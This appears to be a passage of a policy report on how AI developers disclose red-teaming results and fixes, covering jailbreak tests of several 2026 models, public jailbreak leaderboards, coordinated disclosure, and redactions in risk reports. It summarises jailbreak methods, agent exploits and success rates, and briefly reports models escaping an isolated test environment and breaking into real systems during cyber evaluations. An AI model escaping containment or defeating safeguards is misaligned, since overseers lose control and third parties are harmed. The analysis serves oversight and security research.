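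Each new round in effect retested the safeguards as a whole, and they failed every time. OpenAI writes that by launch it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, and elsewhere in the card that it retests jailbreaks after mitigating them. It gives no success rates for the reported jailbreaks, and it doesn't report that the institute tried them again on the launch version. The institute expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. If it is right, the launch fixes addressed the known jailbreaks but left similar ones possible.

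OpenAI released the model anyway. It thinks any model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. It also relies on other barriers, such as account enforcement. The institute's team had information that no ordinary attacker would have, so what took it a few hours might take a criminal days or weeks. OpenAI's argument depends most on how long an attacker would need, but OpenAI doesn't publish an estimate. One may exist, because the card summarises a longer internal report that OpenAI used in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient.

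Four private red-teaming firms also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026. They used an interface that mirrored the product and showed them the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards in response and reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch. This claim is stronger than its claim about the institute's jailbreaks, but OpenAI does not give the number of findings or the result of any retest. OpenAI had also worked with these firms over many earlier launches. That experience helps them find flaws faster, but their findings may resemble those of earlier years, which OpenAI has had more time to defend against.

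### A fix that other people checked

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and three days later suspended it for every customer, along with its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing either model, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality on the spot.

Rep. Liccardo's office published a letter of 18 June to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which describes the licence requirement that the Commerce Department had imposed on 12 June. Lutnick announced on 30 June that the department had withdrawn the controls, and access returned the next day.

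The reason for the controls is less certain. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details, and that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to "diversion risks", which in export control usually means the risk of a product reaching people who shouldn't have it. The evidence linking the jailbreak to the suspension therefore comes from Anthropic's account.

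According to that account, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's first statement described the result as a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. After reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic argued that this gave attackers nothing new, because less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration.

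If that is right, Amazon found a flaw in the safeguards that posed little danger. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get through this margin before it reaches anything dangerous. It says Amazon's technique got only into the margin. Outsiders can check part of the argument by giving other models the same task, once they know what the task was. Anthropic also says that before release its own teams, two governments and several outside organisations attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's finding doesn't contradict that, since nobody has claimed that its technique was universal. Still, a report of a bypass reached the government within three days of release.

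Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This before-and-after claim covers one technique, and Anthropic doesn't report how the classifier handles variations. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often, so readers can't weigh the increase against the 99% figure.

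CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, so Fable 5 is the only one of the six cases in which an outside body other than the one that found the problem examined the fix. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". That description covers both versions, so it is reassuring about Fable 5 in general but doesn't show whether the new classifier improved anything. Anthropic does not mention a retest by Amazon, whose researchers would have known best what to try next.

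### A final version that the finder could not test

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts over many steps. The safeguards mattered because UK AISI ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks, and the model was the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

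OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm that they worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed this in the system card, which is more useful to readers than a vague statement about ongoing collaboration would have been. Still, the most serious finding in the card has no outside retest.

OpenAI says the final version blocked the jailbreaks from its outside campaigns, but the card describes those campaigns separately from the institute's test, so the claim doesn't show whether the six-hour jailbreak was also blocked. OpenAI very probably tried that jailbreak on the updated safeguards. If so, it could have published the result, labelled as its own.

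The problem was also easy to fix after release. Once GPT-5.5 was public, the institute could have attacked the released product, and OpenAI could have added the results to the card. OpenAI did update the card a day after publication, adding details of its safeguards for software developers, but the card still states that the institute was unable to verify the final configuration.

Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in 2026. OpenAI reported fixes afterwards, but the nonprofits had not verified them, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

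### Fixes reported without a retest

In July 2025, CAISI tested how well ChatGPT Agent protected its users from attackers. Early access helped the agency understand how the system was built, and it later attacked the released product. It found two new security vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

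CAISI first thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. On further analysis, it built an exploit that got past those protections about half the time. If the testers had stopped sooner, they might have rated the flaws low priority, and OpenAI could then have accepted the risk in good faith.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report, but that speed doesn't show that the fix was complete. OpenAI neither describes the repair nor mentions a second attempt by CAISI. An afternoon of retesting would have shown whether the original exploit still worked. If an exploit works half the time and the fix changes nothing, five attempts in a row would all fail only about 3% of the time ($0.5^5 \approx 0.03$). Checking for related exploits would have taken longer.

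VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* describes biological testing of the same product, in which 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attack attempts before launch. Sixteen of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the findings helped engineers write fixes. As evidence of improvement, the article cites a 95% score at resisting irrelevant instructions that the agent meets while browsing. That score measures a different weakness, so it doesn't show that the fixes worked. To show that, OpenAI would have needed to repeat the 16 successful attacks and try variations on them.

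In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit in Berkeley, briefly says that its red-teaming of GPT-5 and a benchmark it had disclosed to developers led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. It doesn't say how much the fixes helped. The account is still useful because FAR.AI has no obvious reason to flatter the developers, though it does have a reason to stress its own impact.

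### Tests that no company asked for

FAR.AI later ran a much larger test without an invitation (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). In the week of 13 July 2026, it attacked four leading models with identical methods across five kinds of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tested each model against 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area.

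| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-built attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The gap between the top and bottom halves of the table is too large to be explained by minor flaws in the method. More than three quarters of the expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI had not tuned them to any particular model or kind of harm, so an attacker who did would probably find more. The cost figures are less precise. In its press release, *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once* (2026), FAR.AI explains that they describe an attacker using its own toolkit and measure difficulty, not a market price.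 It also warns that the test detects when a safeguard fails but doesn't measure how much the answer would help a real attacker.

The 448 attacks on Grok 4.5 are different combinations of the same 67 techniques, and experts relied on a small set of the most effective ones. The total is therefore not a count of separate flaws that the developer, xAI, could fix one by one. A single well-aimed safeguard might stop hundreds of the attacks, but xAI could also block 400 exact combinations and leave the underlying weakness in place.

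Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them. They expected exact copies to work less well because developers patch attacks that circulate widely. FAR.AI argues that known defences would cover every weakness it found, and it bases its proposed minimum standard for safeguards on those defences.

The zeros also need careful reading, because the software can produce more than 100 million distinct attacks and the tests tried only a small share of them. By the 3/n rule, even if the 1,000 random attempts were a fair sample, as many as 300,000 of the possible attacks could be universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert-built attacks narrow this somewhat. An attack that succeeded on 70% of requests would also be missing from the count, because the threshold for a universal jailbreak is 75%. FAR.AI stresses in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a clean result certifies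 nothing beyond the attacks it ran.

FAR.AI gave every company its full findings in confidence before publishing, and sent the companies whose models failed the unedited conversations. That gives xAI and Google what they need to reproduce the problems. The leaderboard doesn't record whether they made any changes in response. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear, so a later score may show an improvement, but it will usually be for a different model.

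Gray Swan, the company whose test of hidden instructions OpenAI published in the GPT-6 Astra card, runs a broader public record. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models. For biological and chemical misuse, it gives the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
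| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A person who wants to misuse a model is unlikely to stop after one attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9% chance of success per attempt would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 24 tries, and one with a 6.2% chance would reach that point after about 11. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures only give a sense of scale. Because the odds of success grow with repeated attempts, banning accounts quickly may improve safety more than a slightly better score would.

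Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of models' training data. This makes a low score more credible than one on a published list, which a developer could have trained against, but it also prevents others from inspecting the questions or repeating the test. The tracker also does not follow individual flaws. A lower score from one release to the next would be evidence of better safeguards, but it would not show whether the company had fixed a particular jailbreak that someone had reported.

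The company sources many of its attacks from public competitions, and the latest one shows how much the results depend on who is attacking. In November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success. A company that tested its product with 20 average participants could see most of them fail and badly misjudge how the product would hold up against the best attackers.

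### Why GPT-5.6 failed one test and passed another

The UK institute broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round. Days after the launch, FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol 1,500 ways, in cybersecurity and four other areas, and found no universal jailbreak. These results, available in July 2026, appear contradictory, but both can be accurate because the tests differed in almost every important respect.

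| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Several rounds up to the launch | Week of 13 July, after the launch |
| Version | Safeguards that OpenAI changed between rounds | The released product |
| Access | Monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording, live classifier labels | No attacks that exploit the model's internals |
| Attacks | Developed by experts over hours, with feedback | Prepared in advance and not adjusted to the target |
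| Result | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None in 1,500 attacks |

The explanation most favorable to OpenAI is that FAR.AI tested a later version, after OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks the institute reported. This probably accounts for some of the difference, but the institute expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks, so it did not believe the fixes had solved the problem.

Access and effort seem to explain more. The institute's experts could see how the safeguards judged each attempt, whereas FAR.AI's attacks could not adapt to the target. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive methods, naming Boundary Point Jailbreaking as one example. The institute had announced that method in February as a way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, but whether it used the method on GPT-5.6 is not public. FAR.AI tested whether cheap, widely available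 attacks work, not what a well-informed expert could do.

The institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours in April. In July, FAR.AI ran its attacks on GPT-5.5 as well and found no universal jailbreak. The July result does not show that OpenAI had fixed the April jailbreak, because FAR.AI did not test the April version.

The hours the institute reports are also hard to compare over time. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the rise from minutes to several hours between model generations as a roughly 40-fold improvement, but attackers improve too, as Davies warned. Six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6 might mean that safeguards had stopped improving, or that they had improved but the team attacking them was better informed. To tell which, the institute would have to attack an old model and a new one in the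 same month with the same access.

GPT-5.6 did well in FAR.AI's test, which is the better guide to what a casual attacker can do with public techniques. The institute's result better indicates what a skilled and patient group might manage. A bank worried about nuisance attacks should therefore give more weight to FAR.AI's result, and a government worried about hostile states should give more to the institute's.

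### What testing from outside cannot settle

Outside testers often can't tell which version of a product they are testing. A company can change a filter on its own servers without changing the model's name, and OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to keep adjusting their safeguards after launch. This protects users months sooner than waiting for the next model would, but a researcher who repeats a July test in October may unknowingly be testing a different system. After OpenAI's August update, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use under one name, so even two tests run on the same day could give different results.

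If FAR.AI reran its attacks on Grok 4.5 and they no longer worked, xAI might have strengthened its defences in general, or it might have trained a filter on the findings FAR.AI sent it. FAR.AI could distinguish the two by also testing new combinations of techniques, since its toolkit allows many. A tester with a single jailbreak to report doesn't have other attacks to try.

Companies also control how closely outsiders can look. UK AISI could examine OpenAI's biological safeguards layer by layer in 2025 because OpenAI switched selected ones off for it. An uninvited tester gets only the complete product and may have their account suspended for the kind of activity the test requires. Invited testers depend on the company to give them the right version, which UK AISI did not receive for GPT-5.5. The companies are also the public's source for much of what invited testers find. As of 26 October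 2026, no title in UK AISI's list of posts was about GPT-5.6's safeguards, so the fullest public account of how UK AISI broke them is OpenAI's. Anthropic likewise relayed CAISI's opinion of Fable 5. Even if neither company distorted anything, readers have reason to want the testers' own words, including any caveats that came with "extraordinarily strong".

Even with a stable product and good access, testers usually can't connect an improvement to its cause. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3. Of their 500 expert-built attacks, ten were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none were on the newer one. That drop is unlikely to be luck. In the other four areas, the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one.

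Something therefore changed for biology. xAI may have added a filter for biological requests, trained the new model on a better set of refusals, or made an unrelated change that happened to help. The cause matters to anyone relying on the result, because a filter would protect only the products in which xAI installs it, and an accidental improvement could disappear in the next release. FAR.AI can count the jailbreaks on each version, but only xAI could turn off each possible cause in turn and recount the jailbreaks.

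## Reasons for publishing little, and the replies

Developers, unlike outsiders, can bring back an old version of a chatbot or switch off its filters one at a time, and they could publish much more of what they learn. Some of their reasons for holding back are good, but these mostly justify withholding particular details, such as the wording of an attack, rather than the whole record of what happened after a problem was found.

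Both sides had a chance to argue about this when the US standards agency NIST asked for public comments on the red-teaming guidance that President Biden's executive order required it to write. NIST lists about 250 submissions, most dated 2 February 2024, from software companies, trade associations, campaign groups and private individuals.

### What Google and its critics asked for

In its comment, which Feffer and colleagues quote, Google took cybersecurity as the model. It wrote that many of the flaws AI red teams find "need not be published or reported publicly", except those that users must act to fix, for example by installing an update, and those that somebody has maliciously exploited, with effects on users or customers. Google also wanted developers to have an appropriate period to repair flaws before reporting them.

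This is a fair description of ordinary software practice. Companies constantly test their own products and seldom publish what their testers found, and little harm follows if they fix a flaw before anyone else notices it.

For a chatbot that runs on the company's own machines, though, Google's rule would keep nearly every jailbreak secret, because users never have anything to install. The exception for malicious exploitation applies only if the company notices the misuse, and it covers only harm to users or customers. When a fraudster gets the invented chatbot to write a bank letter, the fraudster is the user, and the victim may be neither a user nor a customer.

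The civil society groups mostly asked instead for changes to who tests models and what support testers get. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted red teams to include people with experience of jailbreaking and people representative of the product's expected users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked for independent auditing and red-teaming, and for tools to help outside teams. The think tank IAPS recommended in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside testers get sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. Google wanted outside red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and Feffer and colleagues point out that it didn't explain how to judge feasibility.

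A company could grant all of these groups' requests about access and still follow Google's rule on publication by inviting independent experts, giving them everything they needed, and binding them to confidentiality. The product might well become safer, but the public would be unable to tell whether it had.

HackerOne, which runs schemes for hackers to report flaws to organisations and has a commercial interest in them, came closer to answering Google. HackerOne (2024) recommended coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the developer agree when to publish, and wanted it to also cover harms unrelated to security and safety. It also warned against letting red-teaming replace vulnerability management, the routine work of tracking and repairing known flaws.

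### What an attacker could learn

The best argument for secrecy is that anyone can use a published jailbreak by copying it into a chatbot, whereas exploiting a software flaw often takes skill. Details of a fix can also help attackers, as they did in the experiment where an AI agent read the defender's patch and then got back in. Even an example of a model's answer about biological weapons might be dangerous, so Anthropic had good reason to withhold its national security findings on Claude 2 until it had a safe way to share them.

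But a red team's file contains much besides working attacks:

| What a company could publish | What a reader would learn | What an attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of findings, by kind and severity | Whether "all findings" means 3 or 300 | Almost nothing |
| Whether anyone retested each fix, and who | Whether the word "mitigated" rests on a test | Almost nothing |
| Hours, people and money spent | How hard the testers looked | Roughly how much effort an attack might take |
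| Success rates before and after the fix | How much harder the attack became | Which harms are still easiest to obtain |
| Areas that nobody tested | What the results leave open | Where to try first |
| Exact inputs that worked | Enough to repeat the test | A ready-made attack |

Feffer and colleagues consider costs relatively safe to release, yet they found no complete figure for any of the six exercises they studied. Developers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts or computing. With full figures, a university or regulator would know whether to budget $50,000 or $5 million for its own test, and whether only the companies can afford this work.

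Feffer and colleagues also want developers to identify significant risk areas that their testers knowingly did not test. This helps attackers slightly more than a cost figure does, but the help is still small because attackers can find weak areas by trying them. Davies's team at the UK institute needed only about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the less defended requests on one model.

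OpenAI's own practice weakens the case for withholding the safer items. For GPT-5.6, it published the computing time it spent on automated attacks and the success rate of one universal jailbreak before and after further mitigations, but not how many flaws the four private firms found. That number seems unlikely to help an attacker more than the published figures would.

A count of incidents needs a stated scope. After Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They included which period, models and kinds of test the runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were only three incidents. By 9 September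 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. Answers about scope would have shown readers how thorough the search was and given attackers very little useful information.

Secrecy also keeps useful warnings from other developers. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped from an isolated test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. It probably needed to know only that such an incident had happened, not the technical details of the flaw that OpenAI's models had used. On a strict reading of Google's rule, OpenAI could have kept quiet, since no malicious person took part and OpenAI's users had nothing to install.

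### How software security handles the same problem

Software developers and security researchers argued about publishing flaws long before chatbots, and many of them settled on coordinated disclosure. A typical case goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the developer, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The two agree on a publication date, or the researcher sets one. Ninety days is common.
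3. The developer confirms the flaw, writes a correction (a patch) and releases it with a notice of the affected versions.
4. The researcher publishes the details, usually with a reference number from a public catalogue, so that anyone can look up whether their version has the flaw.
5. If the developer misses the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway.

The delay gives users time to install the patch, and the researcher's freedom to publish without permission gives the developer a reason to hurry. Google applies this pressure to other companies through Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software and normally gives developers 90 days to fix them. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw to the developer, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without technical details.

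Google could reply that its team mostly examines software that people install themselves, which fits the exception it proposed to NIST. But the early announcement comes before there is a fix to install. Its purpose is to let people know that a flaw exists and that somebody is responsible for fixing it, information that readers of a system card also lack.

### Where the comparison with software fails

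A software patch can remove the faulty code, but further training usually leaves a language model vulnerable to some rewording of the attack. There may therefore be no date on which the fix is complete and the details become safe to publish. Waiting 180 days instead of 90 to publish wouldn't solve this. A developer could instead publish the kind of attack, the model version and the success rates by the usual deadline, and withhold the attack's wording for as long as close variations still work.

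Flaws in a model are also harder to confirm, as Microsoft's red team explained. At DEF CON in 2024, participants practised reporting flaws in a single language model, and CSET reported that the judges worked through the weekend to evaluate every report by hand. A company that invited such reports from millions of users would need a large staff to read them.

A catalogue entry is useful because it lists the versions that have the flaw and the one that doesn't. OpenAI told NIST that it red-teams ChatGPT again when it changes the product's interface, even if the model stays the same. This is sensible, but it means that the model's name alone doesn't identify what the testers attacked.

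A repair to a hosted model reaches every user at once. The developer doesn't have to wait for people to install it, as with ordinary software, so one of the main reasons for delaying publication disappears. A jailbreak for an open-weight model, however, will still work on downloaded copies no matter when the researcher publishes it.

The same technique may also work on several companies' models, so a researcher may have to notify all of them. FAR.AI managed this with its leaderboard, notifying every company in confidence before publishing.

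The divergence attack on ChatGPT suggests that a deadline can be useful even if the fix is incomplete. One case can't show that deadlines generally work, but OpenAI would have had less reason to act without a deadline. Feffer and colleagues argue that if governments make red-teaming a condition of release, there should also be a protocol for mitigating the problems found.

Independent researchers also need some assurance that they won't be punished for reporting a flaw. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* covers a US Justice Department plan to encourage independent security and safety research, and raises the question of whether large AI companies would do the same. Official encouragement may make researchers less afraid of prosecution, but a company can still close the account of anyone who attacks its chatbot.

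Some of the pressure for better treatment comes from industry as well as from the companies' critics. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that seeks a more favourable legal environment for good-faith security research, commented to NIST on AI red-teaming. Many of its members deploy or test AI systems.

### Too much to read, too soon to standardise

Feffer and colleagues accept that releasing all the data from a red-teaming exercise could overwhelm the people it is meant to inform. Few readers would want to go through every question that DeepMind's attacker put to the Gopher chatbot. This is a good reason to publish a summary instead. A developer that publishes a report as long as Anthropic's August Risk Report could include one table of findings, fixes and retests.

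A more serious objection is that methods change too fast to settle on a format. OpenAI dropped or replaced several tests in 2026 because its models had saturated them. If a 2023 rule had required scores on the old tests, it would now produce nearly perfect scores. Google asked NIST to keep its guidelines "flexible".

However, a standard can leave the choice of test open and still require the date, the model version, the number of attempts and a statement of whether anyone retested the fix. Readers need those facts whatever the attack is, even if a new jailbreaking technique has made an old benchmark useless.

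The companies that wrote to NIST also treated standards as worth pursuing. According to Feffer and colleagues, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked for global red-teaming standards, and Meta wanted NIST to collect examples of good practice.

Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) agrees with a congressional committee that AI safety methods are contested and lack scientific validity. Unlike the sceptics, it takes this as a reason for NIST to build a consensus.

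NIST asked for comments again in 2026, on securing AI agents, and received more than 80 substantive replies. According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), their main message was to extend the existing regime instead of building a new one. The comments were about security in general, and some companies may prefer existing frameworks because they are mostly voluntary. Still, those who recommended extending these frameworks probably didn't think the technology moved too fast for any framework.

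### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Commercial sensitivity is a better reason for withholding details of fixes than for withholding results. A full account of how a company trained its model to resist an attack could save a competitor months of work, but the competitor could not copy the fix from a report that the attack's success rate fell from 40% to 5%.

Companies may worry more about being compared with competitors. If one developer reports 40 flaws and another reports none, the first can easily look worse even if it was more careful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework under which the company writes its Risk Reports, describes a similar collective action problem. Anthropic argues there that a developer that pauses alone may let less careful ones set the pace, and it declines to commit to its strictest recommendations unless others do too. Publishing a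 table of retests is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, but the first company to do it still gets worse press. A requirement on all developers would remove that disadvantage.

Companies have reason to worry about legal exposure, because a dated record that a developer knew about a flaw and released the product anyway would help anyone suing it. From the public's point of view this is a weak reason not to publish, since people harmed by the flaw should arguably have that help. However, fear of lawsuits can also reduce testing if lawyers who worry about written findings persuade the company to look for fewer flaws.

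Sometimes the testing itself is legally risky. Google told NIST about the "significant legal implications" of testing in sensitive areas. A tester who checks whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children may commit a crime if it does. A developer can say that it left an area untested for this reason without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Candour, careers and access

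People who build a system often know where it is weak, and a red team learns a lot by asking them. An engineer who expects her remarks to appear in a public report may keep quiet. This is the reasoning behind a warning from 2000 that treating red-teaming as an audit may reduce what people share. The warning is plausible, but it is based on experience with other computer systems, not on measurements of how AI developers behave.

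This reason also applies mainly to conversations during the exercise. A company can keep its notes private, leave out names, and publish a list of confirmed flaws once it has tried to fix them. The engineer's remark would then appear only as an entry in a table.

Anthropic has published at least one frank internal comment. In its review of the draft August Risk Report, the model Mythos 5 wrote that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company". According to The Next Web, senior people had argued both ways. Outsiders rarely learn of such disagreements. But a model has no career to protect, so the example is better evidence of what Anthropic will publish than of what its staff would dare to write.

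Concern for their careers gives internal testers a reason not to recommend blocking a release. To offset this, Feffer and colleagues suggest combining internal and outside testers, provided that some accountability mechanism discloses what the testers recommended and what mitigations followed. Without that disclosure, a company could reject a mixed team's advice to delay a release, and the public would not know the team had given it.

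Outside testers also depend on developers for early access to new models, and a tester who embarrasses a company may lose it. A testing organisation has little to offer without early access, so testers can have good reason to accept limits on what they publish.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its misalignment argument. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they had made minor changes, including to the wording, after feedback from Anthropic. That is good practice, but readers see such disclosures only in published reviews. If a company vetoed one review in five, the reviewers could still truthfully state in the other four that the company had redacted nothing. Readers could rule out hidden vetoes only if the company published the number of reviews it had blocked or gave up the right to block them.

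METR expects different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators. Anthropic's scaling policy already promises more freedom to its formal external reviewers. They may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. These are good conditions, but they may be hard to meet, since Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations exist for this kind of review.

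Under the policy, at least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. An employee who thinks the public version is misleading therefore has ways to object, even if the company decides how to respond.

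### What a reader learns from a redaction

Unlike an ordinary omission, a redaction is visible to readers. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave only misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for removing text. The policy behind the August 2026 report lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, and leaves room for other reasons. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

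Readers learn more from a redaction when its label describes what was removed. The contents list of Anthropic's February Risk Report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and another on the security of model weights, so a reader can see that something is missing and perhaps guess the subject. A label such as "two pages on retests of biological jailbreaks, removed for public safety" would be much more useful, because the reader could tell which of the company's claims depended on the missing evidence.

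The number of redactions is a poor guide to their importance. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the February report, which is about 100 pages long, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. One of those passages could contain the result the whole argument depends on, and only someone who has read it can tell.

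METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was based on an unredacted version of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, and it summarizes the case and the redactions. Anthropic's current policy asks formal reviewers to judge whether the reasons given for redactions are sound and whether the company has reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's. It also asks them to say whether any removed passage matters to their disagreements with the report. This last judgement is the most valuable to readers who can't see the removed text, because it bears directly on how far to trust the report's conclusion.

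Anthropic commits to such a review only if it has concluded that a model covered by the report crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and the report is "significantly redacted". That means the public version omits so much important information that a reader couldn't meaningfully decide whether to agree with the report. A heavily redacted report on less capable models doesn't need an outside reviewer unless the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

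Developers can often replace sensitive text with a less detailed version instead of removing it. Mythos 5 argued that Anthropic could have done this with the incident it cut completely from the August report, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". The invented company could do the same with its bank letters. It could report that a fictional pretext worked in 14 of 20 attempts before the fix and in none of 20 afterwards, and that a different pretext still worked once in 20. It could add that another method, which it won't describe, worked in 9 of 20. A bank would learn not to rely on the fix, and a fraudster would learn that some method still works, which he could have guessed.

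Anthropic's rules on marking redactions apply to its Risk Reports. When a developer leaves a failed retest out of a system card, nothing marks the omission, and readers have no reason to suspect it.

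## Proposed reporting standards and what they ask about fixes

A failed retest is easy to leave out of a report when readers don't expect retest results. If every report had to include them, readers would notice when they were missing. Since 2024, researchers and testing organisations have proposed several lists of what AI developers should report or achieve. Most cover testing in far more detail than fixes.

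### From a list of questions to a standard

To work, a reporting standard needs good questions that stay the same from one report to the next, so that readers can compare reports, and a way of scoring answers on which two readers would roughly agree. Companies also have to adopt it, and someone outside the company has to check the answers.

Climate reporting went through most of this. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that companies at first reported their emissions in inconsistent formats. In 2017 a task force recommended a common format. Researchers used the comparable reports to track companies, and the recommendations later became part of mandatory international standards. After British law required listed firms to publish their emissions every year, those firms reduced them by roughly 8% compared with similar firms elsewhere in Europe.

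Reporting on AI risk is at a much earlier stage. The Hiroshima AI Process framework, an initial attempt at a common format, is voluntary, and nobody verifies what companies report.

Reporting on fixes is also harder to standardise than reporting on emissions because an attack success rate, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, depends on who attacked, how often they tried and how they judged success. A useful standard would have to require reports to include those conditions along with the rate.

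### Questions for a red team

Feffer and colleagues ended their 2024 study with a bank of questions for a red team to answer before, during and after its work. Several bear directly on fixes:

- Before testing: Which version of the model will the team attack, and which guardrails are already in place? What is the threshold of acceptable risk? Can others reproduce the exercise?
- During testing: Do the testers have resources that realistically match those of an attacker?
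- After testing: What measures does the developer propose? How will it evaluate whether they work, who is in charge of carrying them out, and what are the mechanisms of accountability? If the developer withholds or delays details, why?

The question about acceptable risk is the most useful of these because it has to be answered before anyone sees a result. The hypothetical company whose chatbot still wrote bank letters in 9 of 20 attempts would have had to compare that figure with a limit it had already written down.

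The question about whether the measures work is weaker than it looks, because a company can answer it with only a plan. It could write that it will rerun the reported attacks and never publish the results.

Feffer and colleagues propose a shorter list of four items that published reports should include at minimum: the resources the exercise used, whether it succeeded, judged by goals and measures set earlier, the mitigation steps its findings led to, and any other relevant or later evaluation of the system.

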